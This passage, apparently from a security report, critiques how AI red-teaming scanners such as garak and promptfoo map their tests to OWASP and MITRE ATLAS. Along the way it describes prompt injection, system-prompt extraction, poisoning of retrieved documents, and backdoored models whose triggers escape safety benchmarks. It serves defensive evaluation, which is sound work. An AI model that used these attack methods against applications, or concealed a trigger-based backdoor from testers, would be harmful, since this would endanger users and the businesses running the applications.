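How a tool labels its tests can also change the results for each risk. Suppose a scanner makes 100 ordinary prompt injection attempts, of which 10 succeed, and 100 attempts to extract the system prompt, of which 50 succeed. If the tool labels them all as prompt injection, it reports an attack success rate of 30% for that risk. If it labels them separately, it reports 10% for prompt injection and 50% for system prompt leakage. A buyer comparing only the prompt injection results of two tools that label these attacks differently might conclude that one found three times as many weaknesses.

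The tests also differ in ways that the labels don't show. garak takes system prompts from public datasets, gives them to the model, and tries to extract them, which measures how readily the model reveals instructions in general. Promptfoo uses the application's own prompt, which the user supplies. Escape's scanner sends a fixed set of requests and looks for phrases that often appear in system prompts, such as "Your role is", so it doesn't need a copy of the prompt. For the shop, promptfoo's result would be the most direct evidence about its own chatbot, while garak's would be more useful for choosing between models before building a chatbot.

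Searching garak for system prompt leakage by its 2025 number would not find the system prompt probe, which is tagged llm01. The filter "tag:owasp:llm07" matches Agent Breaker, which attacks an agent's tools. To find the system prompt probe, the user would have to know its name or run everything tagged as prompt injection.

### Who decides on a tag

Each tool's makers choose its tags. In garak, the person who writes a probe makes the initial choice, and may be an outside volunteer. A contribution must pass all of garak's automated tests before it is merged. These tests are good at catching misspelled tags, but a person who knows both the probe and the OWASP entry has to judge whether "excessive agency" describes the probe fairly.

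Some odd tags have been published despite any human review. HijackLongPrompt, a close relative of HijackHateHumans, tries to make the model repeat the words "long-prompt". This isn't violent, but the probe has the same three tags for violence that garak gives to the probes that inject "hate-humans" and "kill-humans". Somebody probably copied the whole list from one probe to the next. HijackHateHumans also has a tag for distraction that is missing from its longer version, although both attempt the same thing. The OWASP tag is correct on all of these probes, but it is in the same field as the mistaken tags, so a tag's presence in a published release doesn't prove that anyone has checked it carefully.

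Programmers can also assign tags in bulk. The sixteen training-data probes inherit their tags from two shared pieces of code, and garak's indirect prompt injection probes also inherit theirs from shared code. This keeps related tests consistent and makes corrections easy, because changing two lines would give all sixteen probes the 2025 numbers. But sixteen matching tags may reflect only one or two decisions.

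A single test can legitimately have several tags, because companies report to different audiences. A test for leaked personal data may be relevant to a security team using the OWASP list, a lawyer concerned with European privacy law and an auditor working from an international standard. Promptfoo has presets for all three. Two tags from the OWASP list can also both be correct, because its entries overlap. Counting each tag as a separate test is a mistake, as is treating a single failure as independent evidence of several flaws.

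The company that makes promptfoo decides which plugins belong to each preset. OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it was acquiring the company, subject to the usual closing conditions. It plans to build promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for AI agents in business, and to continue developing the open-source version. The deal would give a leading developer of language models control over a tool that other companies use to test applications built on those models. This is a conflict of interest, though not evidence that any of the assignments are wrong. Because the project is open source, outsiders can compare the presets between releases and see which tests OpenAI adds, moves or removes if the deal closes.

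## How tools map their tests to ATLAS

ATLAS is harder to cover than the OWASP list because many of its techniques happen outside the application. A tester with enough access could look for any of the OWASP risks, but a scanner that sends messages and reads replies cannot detect what attackers do on their own computers.

Attackers use some ATLAS techniques before they send any message. The copy of ATLAS hosted by CIRCL, a Luxembourg computer security centre, includes a technique in which attackers search published research to learn how a company uses machine learning. They can use what they find to build a similar model and practise on it. Another technique, in the copy distributed by MISP, an open-source project for sharing threat information, is to make physical objects such as stickers or T-shirts with patterns that confuse a model. MITRE's *Develop Capabilities* gives the example of setting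 up a website that contains adversarial information.

Other steps in an attack come after the chatbot's reply. If an attacker tricks the online shop's chatbot into revealing a database password, the attacker can then log in to the database and copy the customer records. A scanner normally stops before these steps, once it has evaluated the chatbot's answer.

### Promptfoo's sixteen tactics

Promptfoo maps its plugins to ATLAS by tactic. Its ATLAS page has a table with a preset and a coverage status for each of the 16 tactics. The status is "Mapped checks" for 15 tactics and "Coverage gap: no direct checks" for AI Model Access.

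Promptfoo could have claimed coverage of all 16 tactics by counting AI Model Access, which concerns how attackers get to use a model. One of that tactic's techniques is to query the model through its normal interface, and every promptfoo scan does that. Counting it would have meant little, because a public chatbot is designed to answer anyone.

Further down the same page, however, promptfoo offers a configuration "for complete MITRE ATLAS threat coverage across all tactics". It combines the preset for the whole list with attacks in three languages, two kinds of jailbreak and two ways of encoding the text. None of these additions tests AI Model Access, so the configuration can test at most 15 tactics. Developers who copy it without reading the table may not learn about the gap.

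The page lists the plugins for six of the 15 mapped tactics. The lists have 30 entries but only 24 different plugins, because some plugins serve several tactics. The plugin for indirect prompt injection, for example, appears under Initial Access, AI Attack Staging and Exfiltration. This is reasonable, since an attacker could use an injection for any of these purposes, but it means a single flaw in the shop's chatbot could produce failures under three tactics.

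The assignments for **Resource Development** are much harder to defend. Its three plugins send prompts requesting help with cybercrime, illegal drugs and indiscriminate weapons. MITRE's *Resource Development* defines the tactic as creating, buying or stealing resources that support an attack, such as infrastructure and accounts. The attacker then uses these resources against the application. If the shop's chatbot refuses to explain how to make a drug, that does not show whether someone has registered a lookalike web address or opened fake customer accounts.

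The cybercrime plugin fits this tactic best, because an attacker could ask the chatbot to write malicious code, and developing such code is one of the tactic's techniques. But the attacker could probably get the same code from another model, so the chatbot's refusal would do little to protect the shop. The drugs and weapons plugins test content moderation, which matters for a public chatbot. All three plugins also belong to promptfoo's "harmful" group, which runs under Impact, so a user who runs both presets gets a second tactic ticked without running any new kind of test.

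**Reconnaissance** has four plugins, and two of them fit fairly well. One tries to extract the system prompt and another probes the limits of each user's role, and both would help someone plan an attack. The third checks whether the application discloses internal policies. The fourth, "competitors", looks for mentions of rival companies, on the grounds that the application shouldn't reveal competitive information. Telling a customer that a rival sells the same product for less may lose the company a sale, but it doesn't help an attacker work out how to break in.

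All four plugins also depend on the application's replies. None of them could detect an attacker who studies the shop's published research.

### From tactics to techniques

Promptfoo maps tests to 15 of the 16 ATLAS tactics, or 94%. But a tactic can be counted as covered with one test for one technique, so a tool can cover a high share of tactics while testing a low share of techniques.

Version 5.5.0 of ATLAS has 101 techniques and 66 sub-techniques, according to Sunglasses' *Compliance & Framework Mappings*, a page from the makers of a security scanner. A tool that tested a different technique for each of 15 tactics would cover about 15% of the techniques. It might need fewer techniques to cover all 15 tactics, because some belong to more than one. Wiz's *poison ai training data*, an entry in the security company's threat catalogue, lists Poison Training Data under both Resource Development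 and Persistence.

Promptfoo names six techniques and states that its plugins map to them:

- Craft Adversarial Data (AML.T0043)
- LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051)
- Exfiltration via AI Inference API (AML.T0024)
- Poison Training Data (AML.T0020)
- Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086)
- AI Agent Tool Poisoning (AML.T0110)

The coverage figure depends heavily on what one counts:

| Unit of counting | Covered | In ATLAS | Coverage |
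|---|---|---|---|
| Tactics with mapped checks | 15 | 16 | 94% |
| Techniques, if each of those tactics had one of its own | 15 | 101 | 15% |
| Techniques that promptfoo names | 6 | 101 | 6% |
| The same six, counted against techniques and sub-techniques together | 6 | 167 | 4% |

The 6% probably underestimates what promptfoo can test, because the company presents the six techniques as examples. Its plugins for SQL injection and for requests to internal servers may well correspond to other techniques. To find the real figure, someone would have to match each plugin to techniques and decide what counts as a match. Even one of the six, tampering with training data, is something promptfoo can at best test for indirectly, because its plugins send prompts to a finished application.

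### Tools that map to individual techniques

AdversaryPilot's *MITRE ATLAS AI Red Teaming Planner* describes an open-source program that recommends attacks for a tester to run. Its makers write that they have mapped all 70 of its "attack techniques" to ATLAS, and call it the most comprehensive planner of its kind. A hurried reader could take this to mean 70 of the 101 techniques in ATLAS, or 69%. But the 70 are AdversaryPilot's own attacks. The page lists 51 of them with their ATLAS labels, which refer to only six techniques:

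| ATLAS technique | Subject | Attacks listed |
|---|---|---|
| AML.T0051 | Prompt injection, including its indirect form | 34 |
| AML.T0024 | Extracting data or a model through queries | 7 |
| AML.T0020 | Poisoning training data | 6 |
| AML.T0018 | Tampering with a model | 2 |
| AML.T0010 | Supply chain compromise | 1 |
| AML.T0040 | Access to a model through its query interface | 1 |
| Total | | 51 |

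Measured this way, AdversaryPilot covers 6% of ATLAS techniques, and two-thirds of the listed attacks are in one row. The 34 attacks in that row range from role-play to slow persuasion over many messages, but a chart of ATLAS techniques would show them all as a single coloured box.

Some of AdversaryPilot's ATLAS labels are wrong. It labels the fast gradient sign method as Poison Training Data, but that attack makes small, calculated changes to an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, so that an already trained model misclassifies it. The attacker doesn't change the training data. AdversaryPilot gives the same label to physical patterns that fool a camera. Craft Adversarial Data would suit both attacks better.

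Other labels are too broad. AdversaryPilot labels attacks that poison an agent's tools or corrupt its memory as prompt injection, although ATLAS has separate techniques for tool poisoning and context poisoning. It labels data theft through an agent's tools as querying a model, although ATLAS has a separate technique for this kind of theft. If its makers corrected these three labels and moved the altered inputs to Craft Adversarial Data, the same 51 attacks would represent ten techniques instead of six, and coverage would rise from 6% to 10%.

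Sunglasses is a scanner with 856 patterns for recognising attacks, which its makers have grouped into 55 categories and mapped to ATLAS techniques. One of these techniques is Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool. The attacker publishes the tool, but it still has to reach the victim, where a scanner that inspects an agent's files may detect it. This is a better way to cover an attacker's preparations than asking a chatbot about drugs. The makers of Sunglasses also promise to state what their product doesn't cover. They claim to cover seven of the ten risks on the 2025 OWASP list and refer users to other tools for the remaining three.

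At the other extreme, LatticeFlow AI, which sells software for evaluating AI systems, includes ATLAS in its catalogue of frameworks but maps no tests to it. The ATLAS entry contains no risks or controls and has the note "No evaluation mapping defined yet". A buyer who saw ATLAS in a list of frameworks without opening the entry might assume that the platform could test for it.

MITRE has its own testing software. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* lists Arsenal, an add-on for MITRE's program for automating simulated attacks, Caldera, among the free tools for ATLAS. In May 2026, Cunningham and Dotter reported that a MITRE project had written newer code for simulating attacks on AI systems, with a choice of models to attack. Its first scenarios included prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. MITRE planned to publish the code and connect it to Caldera, but buyers couldn't yet use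 it to check a vendor's claims. AdversaryPilot already has far more attacks for prompt injection than for any other technique, so these scenarios would do little to fill the gaps elsewhere in ATLAS.

### The precedent of ATT&CK

Vendors advertised their coverage of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue, well before ATLAS became popular. Virkud and colleagues studied the practice in a paper presented at USENIX Security in 2024. The endpoint detection products they examined work largely by rules, each of which searches for a particular kind of suspicious activity. For example, one rule searches for the use of a Windows utility to erase system logs and is tagged with the technique Indicator Removal.

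The researchers collected the rules of Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic in October 2022. They left out rules without an ATT&CK tag and those that the vendors had withdrawn or not finished. They then compared the tags with version 11 of ATT&CK. Splunk and Elastic also give their rules risk scores, so the researchers could recalculate coverage using only the rules that the vendors themselves considered high-risk:

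| | Carbon Black | Splunk | Elastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged rules | 867 | 911 | 473 |
| Techniques covered | 105 (55%) | 100 (52%) | 92 (48%) |
| Tactics covered | 13 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| Techniques covered by high-risk rules | No risk scores | 25% | 26% |
| Tactics covered by high-risk rules | No risk scores | 13 of 14 | 12 of 14 |

Without their lower-risk rules, Splunk and Elastic each covered about half as many techniques but only one fewer tactic. This is a good reason to distrust a scanner's claim to cover nearly all ATLAS tactics.

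The gaps were largest at the start of an attack. Together, the three products had rules for 18 of the 19 techniques in Persistence, but only four of the ten in Reconnaissance and two of the seven in Resource Development. Carbon Black had no rules for Resource Development, and Elastic had none for Reconnaissance. These products can monitor everything that happens on a computer, far more than a prompt scanner can, yet their developers wrote few rules for the attacker's preparations. Promptfoo, by contrast, marks both Reconnaissance and Resource Development as having mapped checks.

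Three of the researchers read MITRE's descriptions of the 53 techniques that had no rule in any product. They judged that the known ways to detect 21 of them worked poorly, that 13 involved systems other than the monitored computers, and that eight took place on other organisations' sites, such as social media. A vendor could still write rules for some of these techniques to raise its score, but Virkud and colleagues warn that this could make its rules worse.

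The number of rules also varied among covered techniques. Carbon Black had 142 rules for a single technique, the misuse of trusted Windows programs to run malicious code. In each product, between 10% and 13% of the covered techniques had just one rule. Sigma, a crowdsourced collection of 2,195 rules, had the highest coverage in the study, at 79%. The researchers reported Sigma separately because its quality control may be less consistent.

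The products in the study mostly disagreed about which techniques to assign to the same threat. The researchers compared rules for 37 threats, which had 296 technique labels in total, and the products agreed on 37 of those labels, or 12.5%. For 19 of the threats, no two products agreed on a single technique. All three products had rules for the criminal group FIN7, and none of the 14 techniques in those rules appeared in more than one product's rules.

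Some of this disagreement is expected, because a criminal group does many things and each vendor may look for a different one. But the researchers also found near-identical rules with different labels. Elastic and Splunk both look for certain uses of nslookup, a standard program for finding internet addresses, and their rules differ by one command option. Elastic tags its rule with the tactic Command and Control, which would lead an analyst to suspect that an intruder was controlling the computer remotely, while Splunk uses Exfiltration, which would suggest data theft.

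When Virkud and colleagues presented these findings to MITRE, one staff member said the variety of labels could be a good thing. The researchers partly agree, because an experienced analyst who uses a label to understand an alert can cope with several reasonable labels for one event. But counting labels to compare products is misleading unless every vendor assigned them in the same way.

Buyers do compare products by coverage. Virkud and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which 57% of security professionals used ATT&CK to judge how well their products worked. Staff at a company that assesses cyber risk told the researchers that customers often chose products by their advertised coverage and took 90% coverage to mean "90% secure".

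The study is a limited guide to AI scanners. The researchers chose the three products partly because they could access the rules, and those rules detect attacks, whereas scanners launch them. ATT&CK has also grown since, from 191 techniques for business networks to 227 in MITRE's October 2026 release, so Splunk's 100 techniques from 2022 would be at most 44% of the current list. But developers assign tags in much the same way in both kinds of product, and the AdversaryPilot labels suggest that assigning them is no easier with ATLAS.

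Running attacks against a product gives better evidence than counting its labels. MITRE has done this in a series of public evaluations of endpoint products. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) analysed several years of the results and considered the confidence of each detection as well as coverage. Virkud and colleagues found at least 19 vendors that used ATT&CK in their advertising, 12 of them to promote their performance in these evaluations. The advertisements reported broad figures such as coverage, although MITRE's guidelines recommend studying the individual detections.

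### MITRE's warnings about coverage charts

The usual coverage chart is a grid with a column for each tactic and a box for each technique, coloured green where a product has coverage. Elastic's *MITRE coverage* describes such a grid, which the software fills in from the detection rules a customer has installed. Customers can use the grid to find techniques for which they have no rule.

In *Get Started*, MITRE advises ATT&CK users not to aim for 100% coverage, because not every technique applies to every organisation. It also tells them not to colour a technique's box green after identifying one way to carry it out, since attackers usually have several. MITRE warns that the grid contains only already observed behaviour, so attackers may use methods that are not on it.

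MITRE still accepts some use of charts. *Getting Started with ATT&CK* (Applebaum, 2021) recommends grading each box by whether the user has low, some or high confidence that a tool will raise an alert. The grade depends on where the tool runs, what data it monitors, and whether it looks for behaviour or for a fixed list of known signs. Applebaum admits that this information can be hard to find, because not all vendors publish it and searches often turn up marketing material instead. He advises teams to check the chart from time to time by simulating attacks.

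*Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) proposes replacing the green box with a fraction. MITRE has catalogued "implementations", which are distinct ways to carry out an ATT&CK technique. For example, an attacker who wants Windows to run a program at a set time could use a PowerShell script, edit the registry directly or type a command. These methods leave different traces, so a rule that catches one may miss the others. If an organisation's rules can detect two of a technique's eight known implementations, its coverage of that technique is 2/8. An ordinary chart would show the same green box for this organisation as for one that can detect all eight.

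Feffer also scores the quality of each detection by its robustness and precision. Robustness is how hard the detection is for an attacker to avoid. A rule that looks for a particular file name scores poorly because the attacker can rename the file. Precision is how well a rule distinguishes an attack from normal activity. MITRE has built a calculator that computes all three measures from an organisation's rules.

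The calculator is for detection rules and ATT&CK, but a buyer could apply the same idea to a scanner by listing the ways to carry out an ATLAS technique against a particular application. For prompt injection against the shop's chatbot, the list might be a message in the chat window, an old support ticket, the returns policy and the output of the refund tool. A scanner that sends all its attacks through the chat window would score 1/4.

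## OWASP risks that attack prompts alone cannot test

Sending attacks through more entry points can improve a scanner's tests for prompt injection, but it helps much less with five of the ten OWASP risks: supply chain, data and model poisoning, vector and embedding weaknesses, unbounded consumption, and improper output handling. The evidence for these risks is mostly outside the model's replies, such as in model files, training records, search indexes and server logs.

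Promptfoo's guide to the 2025 OWASP list describes tests for all five. Some use only prompts, while others examine files or plant documents in the application, so the guide illustrates the limits of each kind of test.

### Supply chain

On 24 March 2026, an attacker compromised LiteLLM, a Python package that developers use to connect applications to language models. The package had more than 95 million downloads a month. According to Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, two versions contained code that stole passwords, keys and other credentials and sent them to the attacker's server. The code could do this without changing the model's replies, so a scanner could have sent an affected application thousands of hostile prompts and received normal answers.

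A company needed a list of its installed packages and their versions to find out whether it was affected. OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* recommends keeping such a list, called a software bill of materials, and checking files with digital signatures and hashes. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, so it changes if someone swaps the file. But a matching hash doesn't show that the original file was safe, because an attacker who gets a malicious version onto the official download site will usually get its hash listed there too.

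OWASP's entry also includes problems that no technical test would find. For example, a model provider might change its terms to let it train on customers' data unless they opt out. To catch this, somebody at the shop has to read the new terms.

Promptfoo's *LLM Supply Chain Security* divides supply chain threats into malicious code, which calls for scanning the model's files, and changes in behaviour, which call for repeatedly testing the running model. Promptfoo warns that a file can pass every static check and still behave dangerously, and that a model behind an API can change without notice.

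The OWASP guide's example for this risk tests behaviour by running the same attacks on two versions of GPT-4o, the one in use and a proposed replacement, so that the developer can compare the results. Promptfoo's *Detecting Model Drift with Red Teaming* adds questions with fixed answers and a script that raises an alarm when fewer than 95% of the tests pass.

This is a good use of prompts because they could show the shop that its chatbot had become easier to talk into a refund after the provider updated the model. They wouldn't show why, since an ordinary update and deliberate tampering can both lower the pass rate. A tampered model might also pass as often as before. OWASP describes an attacker who trains a model to score well on safety benchmarks and misbehave only in response to specific triggers.

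None of these comparisons would have detected the LiteLLM attack. PromptShield, another scanner maker, says it does not test for supply chain compromise through the application's endpoint. It tells customers to compare hashes and signed file lists when they build the application. Spring writes in SC Media that none of the attacks in a series of supply chain compromises "needed prompt injection or clever jailbreaks".

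### Scanners for model files

Promptfoo also makes ModelAudit, which looks for malicious code in model files. Promptfoo's *Model Scanning* lists more than 30 file formats that ModelAudit can read. Without loading the model, the tool searches each file for embedded programs, passwords, suspicious network addresses and instructions that would run code. It returns a separate result code when a scan is inconclusive, so a developer can tell an unreadable file from a clean one.

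ModelAudit scans model files, which attack prompts cannot do. But it is a separate command with its own installation, so running promptfoo's OWASP preset doesn't scan any files. It is also useful only to companies that have model files. A company that accesses its main model through an API has no file for that model to scan, though it may have downloaded a smaller model to run its document search.

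Many downloadable models still use pickle, the storage format that can run code when a program loads the file. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, and found pickle-based models in 9.3% of them. They then tested four scanners, including their own, DITTO, on 959 harmless files and 92 malicious ones.

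The researchers counted a malicious file as missed only if the scanner had finished analysing it. On that basis, PickleScan missed none and ModelScan missed 8.4%. The detection figures below follow from the paper's published rates, but they count a malicious file as undetected if the scanner couldn't analyse it:

| Scanner | Files analysed, out of 1,051 | Malicious files detected, out of 92 | False alarms among harmless files analysed |
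|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 | 76 (83%) | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | 1,033 | 84 (91%) | 28.7% |
| Fickling | 1,039 | 82 (89%) | 99.5% |
| DITTO | 1,051 | 92 (100%) | 0.7% |

Which count matters more depends on what happens when a scan fails. A careful engineer would set the file aside, but an automated process might let it through.

Some scanners also raise many false alarms. Fickling detected 89% of the malicious files, but it also flagged nearly every harmless one, so its warnings are almost no help in identifying dangerous files. PickleScan would wrongly flag about 287 of every 1,000 harmless files. Qin and colleagues explain that the older scanners judge a file mainly by the names of the functions it imports, and that legitimate models often use the same functions as attackers. DITTO follows what the file does with each function and uses a language model to judge whether the purpose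 is malicious.

DITTO's perfect detection rate deserves some caution, because DITTO's developers also assembled the test files and the result depends on which language model does the judging. DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files when GPT-4.1-nano replaced the default model. According to Qin and colleagues, those 24 files demonstrated an attack without doing real damage.

Other test files can produce very different results. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a test of Hugging Face's built-in scanners on malicious files made by the researchers. PickleScan detected none, because it classified them all as a file type it doesn't check. A scanner from the security company JFrog caught some. An older paper, *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024), reports that Hugging Face's scanner flagged 38% of 13,466 files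 that used unsafe storage methods. An attacker could have abused those methods, but the files weren't necessarily malicious, so 38% is not a detection rate for attacks.

Qin and colleagues' comparison did not include ModelAudit. Chhabria's *Open-Sourcing ModelAudit* reports that promptfoo tried the tool on thousands of real models with no false positives. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many malicious files ModelAudit would catch. In *ModelAudit vs ModelScan*, promptfoo co-founder Webster compares the two tools on documented flaws, but with only 11 test files, so each file changes a score by nine percentage points.

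### Data and model poisoning

Poisoning changes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so a scan for malicious code can easily miss it. ModelAudit includes a statistical check for unusual weights. The *ModelAudit* page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, used to say the tool detects "backdoors". It now says "potential backdoor indicators", which more accurately describes what such a check can find.

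Backdoors are also hard to find with prompts, because the tester doesn't know the trigger. Suppose an attacker has poisoned the shop's model so that it approves any refund when the customer mentions a particular eight-character code. If each character is one of 26 letters or ten digits, there are about 2.8 trillion possible codes. A scanner that tried a million of them would have roughly one chance in 2.8 million of finding the right one, and a normal scan wouldn't try codes at all.

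Promptfoo acknowledges that it "can't directly prevent training data poisoning". Its preset's tests for harmful content, overreliance and hallucination could expose crude poisoning that made a model generally abusive or unreliable, but they would probably miss the refund code.

A failed test is also weak evidence of poisoning. Models invent facts and accept false claims without being poisoned, so a chatbot that makes up a returns policy most likely has an ordinary fault. The failure would be stronger evidence if the shop had run the same tests on an earlier, trusted version. Promptfoo's suggestion to run large sets of prompts and look for inconsistent answers would benefit from the same comparison.

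OWASP AI Exchange places poisoning detection under model performance validation, which checks a model against examples of its intended behaviour and is separate from simulated attacks. For the shop, the examples might be several hundred past refund requests with the correct decisions. This check is more likely than hostile prompts to reveal that a model now favours one supplier's products, but it can't reveal a trigger that none of the examples contain.

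The most direct evidence of poisoning is in the records of how the model was made. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* recommends tracking where training data came from, keeping versions of each dataset, and monitoring training loss, a measure of the model's errors during training. If the shop trained its model on old customer conversations, it could compare two versions of that dataset and find a batch that nobody recognised. If it rents the model, only the provider can do this for the original training data. Promptfoo's *Defending Against Data Poisoning Attacks on LLMs* also recommends tracking the origin of data, and warns that backdoored models can create "a false perception of safety".

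Attackers can also poison the documents an application uses to generate answers. This is much easier to test, because the shop can plant a document and check how the application responds. Promptfoo has a utility for this, but describes it under vector and embedding weaknesses.

### Vector and embedding weaknesses

The shop's chatbot looks up support tickets and policies before it answers, a design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The application converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores the embeddings in an index. When a customer asks a question, the application converts it into an embedding too and retrieves the passages with the most similar embeddings.

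OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* describes several risks in systems that retrieve documents using embeddings. The index may return one customer's documents in response to another customer's question. Someone who obtains the stored embeddings may be able to reconstruct much of the original text. An attacker may also add a document that changes the answers, such as a CV with an invisible instruction to recommend the candidate.

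Promptfoo's guide suggests three access-control tests for this risk. They check whether a user can exceed their role's permissions, reach another user's records, or carry out an action reserved for someone else. All three work through the application's replies. If the chatbot tells one customer what another has ordered, the tester has proved a serious flaw without access to the index.

A test that finds no leak proves much less. Suppose Anna's support ticket contains the made-up phrase "copper lantern 4471", and Ben asks the chatbot about copper lanterns. The index might return Anna's ticket, and the model might leave it out of its answer. In the chat window, this looks the same as if the index had correctly withheld the ticket.

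OWASP AI Exchange tells testers to query the index directly, using the credentials of different users, and to compare the results with each user's permissions in the original system. If Ben's search returns Anna's ticket, the index fails the test, even if the model never mentions the ticket. This is stricter than promptfoo's tests, and it should be, because the model could still reveal the ticket if Ben rephrased his question or the shop switched to a model that discloses more of what it retrieves. In some applications, customers have no credentials for the index, so the tester would have to call the application's search function with each customer's identity instead.

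The Exchange has a similar procedure for planted instructions. To follow it, the shop would:

1. Submit a support ticket containing a harmless test instruction, and let the application process it in the usual way.
2. Search the index to confirm that the ticket comes up.
3. Ask the chatbot a related question and see whether it follows the instruction.

Without the second step, the shop couldn't tell whether the model had resisted the instruction or had never received the ticket. The Exchange also recommends planting instructions in documents that rank low in the search results, because later stages of the search may move them up.

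Promptfoo's plugin for indirect prompt injection puts the hostile text straight into the prompt, bypassing the search index. This tests how the model reacts to the text, but not whether an attacker could get the text into the index or whether a search would retrieve it.

The document-poisoning utility comes closer to the Exchange's procedure. The user gives it documents and a goal, such as extracting API keys, and it writes poisoned versions. The user then adds these to the knowledge base and runs a scan to see whether they produce the intended result. One of promptfoo's examples is a document meant to make the chatbot announce that the company is closing and giving away its products.

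However, if the shop's own engineers add the document, they haven't tested whether an outsider could. The Exchange says to use access an attacker would realistically have, such as a comment on a support ticket or a file upload. It also suggests forging a document's author or date to see whether the application trusts it more.

Two of the Exchange's other procedures don't involve the model. In one, the tester reads the stored embeddings, as a thief with a stolen backup could, and tries to reconstruct the text. In the other, the tester deletes or restricts a document and checks that it is also gone from the index and any saved search results. If Anna asks the shop to erase her ticket, removing it from the ticketing system may leave a copy in the index. A prompt might reveal this copy, but searching the index directly is much more reliable.

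The Exchange warns that many failures in these systems come from configuration and "won't be caught by prompt-only red teaming". Prompts can test one part of OWASP's entry, the risk that connecting a model to documents changes its tone. OWASP gives the example of an assistant that starts to answer a worried student coldly. The developer can ask the same questions with and without the documents and compare the replies.

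### Unbounded consumption

Prompts are more useful for testing this risk, since any user can try to make an application do too much work. The application may lack a limit on the length of a request, the number of requests or the total cost.

Promptfoo's example prompts the model to repeat the word "company" forever and checks that the reply is shorter than 1,000 characters. If the reply is 50,000 characters long, the tester has found that a length limit is missing, without needing access to the system's internals.

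A short reply can still be expensive to produce. The shop's chatbot might search its documents 40 times, or generate pages of hidden reasoning, before replying that it can't find the order. Promptfoo's check would pass this reply. A slow response would hint at the extra work, but a busy server can also slow replies. The shop's own records of searches, model usage and cost would show whether the chatbot had done the extra work.

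Limiting the length of each reply doesn't limit the total cost either. A 1,000-character reply in English is about 250 tokens, the units of text providers usually charge for. At an invented price of $10 per million tokens, it costs a quarter of a cent. An attacker who obtained a million such replies would cost the shop $2,500, even though each reply would pass the length check.

Promptfoo therefore also recommends sending repeated requests to check for a rate limit. This can show that one account can send, say, 500 requests in a minute, but not what would happen if an attacker used 1,000 accounts, unless the tester has that many. Respan, which sells testing software for AI agents, points out in its guide to the 2026 list that limiting requests isn't enough if each one can be expensive. It recommends a firm spending limit as well.

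The shop could test a spending ceiling by setting it to $5 on a copy of the application, sending requests that should cost more than that, and checking the provider's bill. Running this test on the live chatbot could shut out real customers or run up the costs that the ceiling is meant to prevent.

This risk also includes model copying, which prompts are least useful for detecting. Each query and answer can look ordinary while the attacker collects the answers to train another model. The shop would have to look for unusual patterns in its usage logs and check whether its limits would stop someone from collecting enough answers to train a useful model.

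### Improper output handling

For this risk, promptfoo's guide recommends generating potentially malicious output and verifying that the application makes it safe. That is the right test, because the flaw is in the program that receives the output. However, the guide's example only asks the model for some HTML, the code used to build web pages, and fails the reply if it contains `<script>`, which marks the start of a small program. It doesn't check what the application does with the reply.

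This can produce errors in both directions. If the shop's website displays model output as plain text, a customer who asks for a script will see the code, but nothing will run. The reply fails the test even though the application handled it correctly. A programming assistant would almost inevitably fail the same test, because its job is to write code.

A dangerous reply can also pass. The example checks for an exact piece of text, so it would miss `<script src="...">`, a common way to load a script from another address. It would also miss a harmful database command, which contains no script tag. The catalogue has a plugin for SQL injection, an attack on databases, but the guide doesn't mention it under this risk.

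Better evidence comes from the program that receives the output. A tester could get the chatbot to output a harmless script that changes the colour of the page, then open the reply in a browser and see whether the colour changes. For a database, the tester could check the log for the executed command. The browser test needs no special access, since any customer can open the chat page. But a scanner that reads replies through an API never displays them, so it can't detect the result.

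For AI agents, OWASP AI Exchange also recommends testing some of these controls without the model. The tester sends a crafted command straight to the layer that is supposed to check commands. In the shop's case, this could be a request to refund £5,000 on a £20 order. If the refund system accepts it, the system has a flaw that a prompt scan might never find, because the model might always refuse to make the request.

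Respan reports that the 2026 edition also includes insecure code written by programming assistants. A tester can find this problem in the reply itself by asking for code and having an expert or a code-analysis program check it for security flaws. A prompt scanner could therefore cover this part of the entry well while missing most of the rest.

### Evidence needed for each risk

Respan recommends sorting tests by the access they need before starting, so that nobody mistakes an inconclusive result for a pass. For these five risks, the sorting looks like this:

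| Risk | Evidence needed | Are outside prompts enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | A list of packages, models and datasets with their versions; signatures and hashes; scans of packages and model files | No. Repeated tests can show that a model's behaviour has changed, but not why. |
| Data and model poisoning | The origin and history of the training data; comparison with a trusted version of the model | No. They may reveal obvious damage, but will probably miss a backdoor with an unknown trigger. |
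| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Search results under different users' credentials; the stored embeddings; the index after a deletion | Only for leaks and planted instructions that affect a reply. |
| Unbounded consumption | Usage and cost for each request and each user; behaviour under heavy load | Partly. They can show that limits on reply length or request rate are missing, but not what the work costs. |
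| Improper output handling | What the browser, database or other program does with the output | Only for insecure code in the reply itself. Other flaws require a check of the receiving program. |

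## How many attacks stand behind a label, and of what kind

Scanners test prompt injection better than any other OWASP risk because the attack is text, which a scanner can send, and the reply often shows whether it worked. Still, a result labelled "prompt injection" can mean very different things.

AVID (2026) lists garak's results for Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, a model from Moonshot AI, on probes that hide an instruction inside a longer text. The model resisted 55 of 256 attempts when it had to translate the text from English into French, and 84 of 256 on the Chinese version of the probe. When the text was a set of facts about the Eiffel Tower, it resisted 215 of 256.

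All three probes carry garak's tag for prompt injection. A tool with only the French probe would report an attack success rate of 79% for this model, and a tool with only the Eiffel Tower probe would report 16%.

### Variants of prompt injection

In a direct injection, the attacker types the hostile instruction into the chat. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts it in something the application will read later, such as a support ticket. An application can resist one and be vulnerable to the other, for instance if it filters only chat messages.

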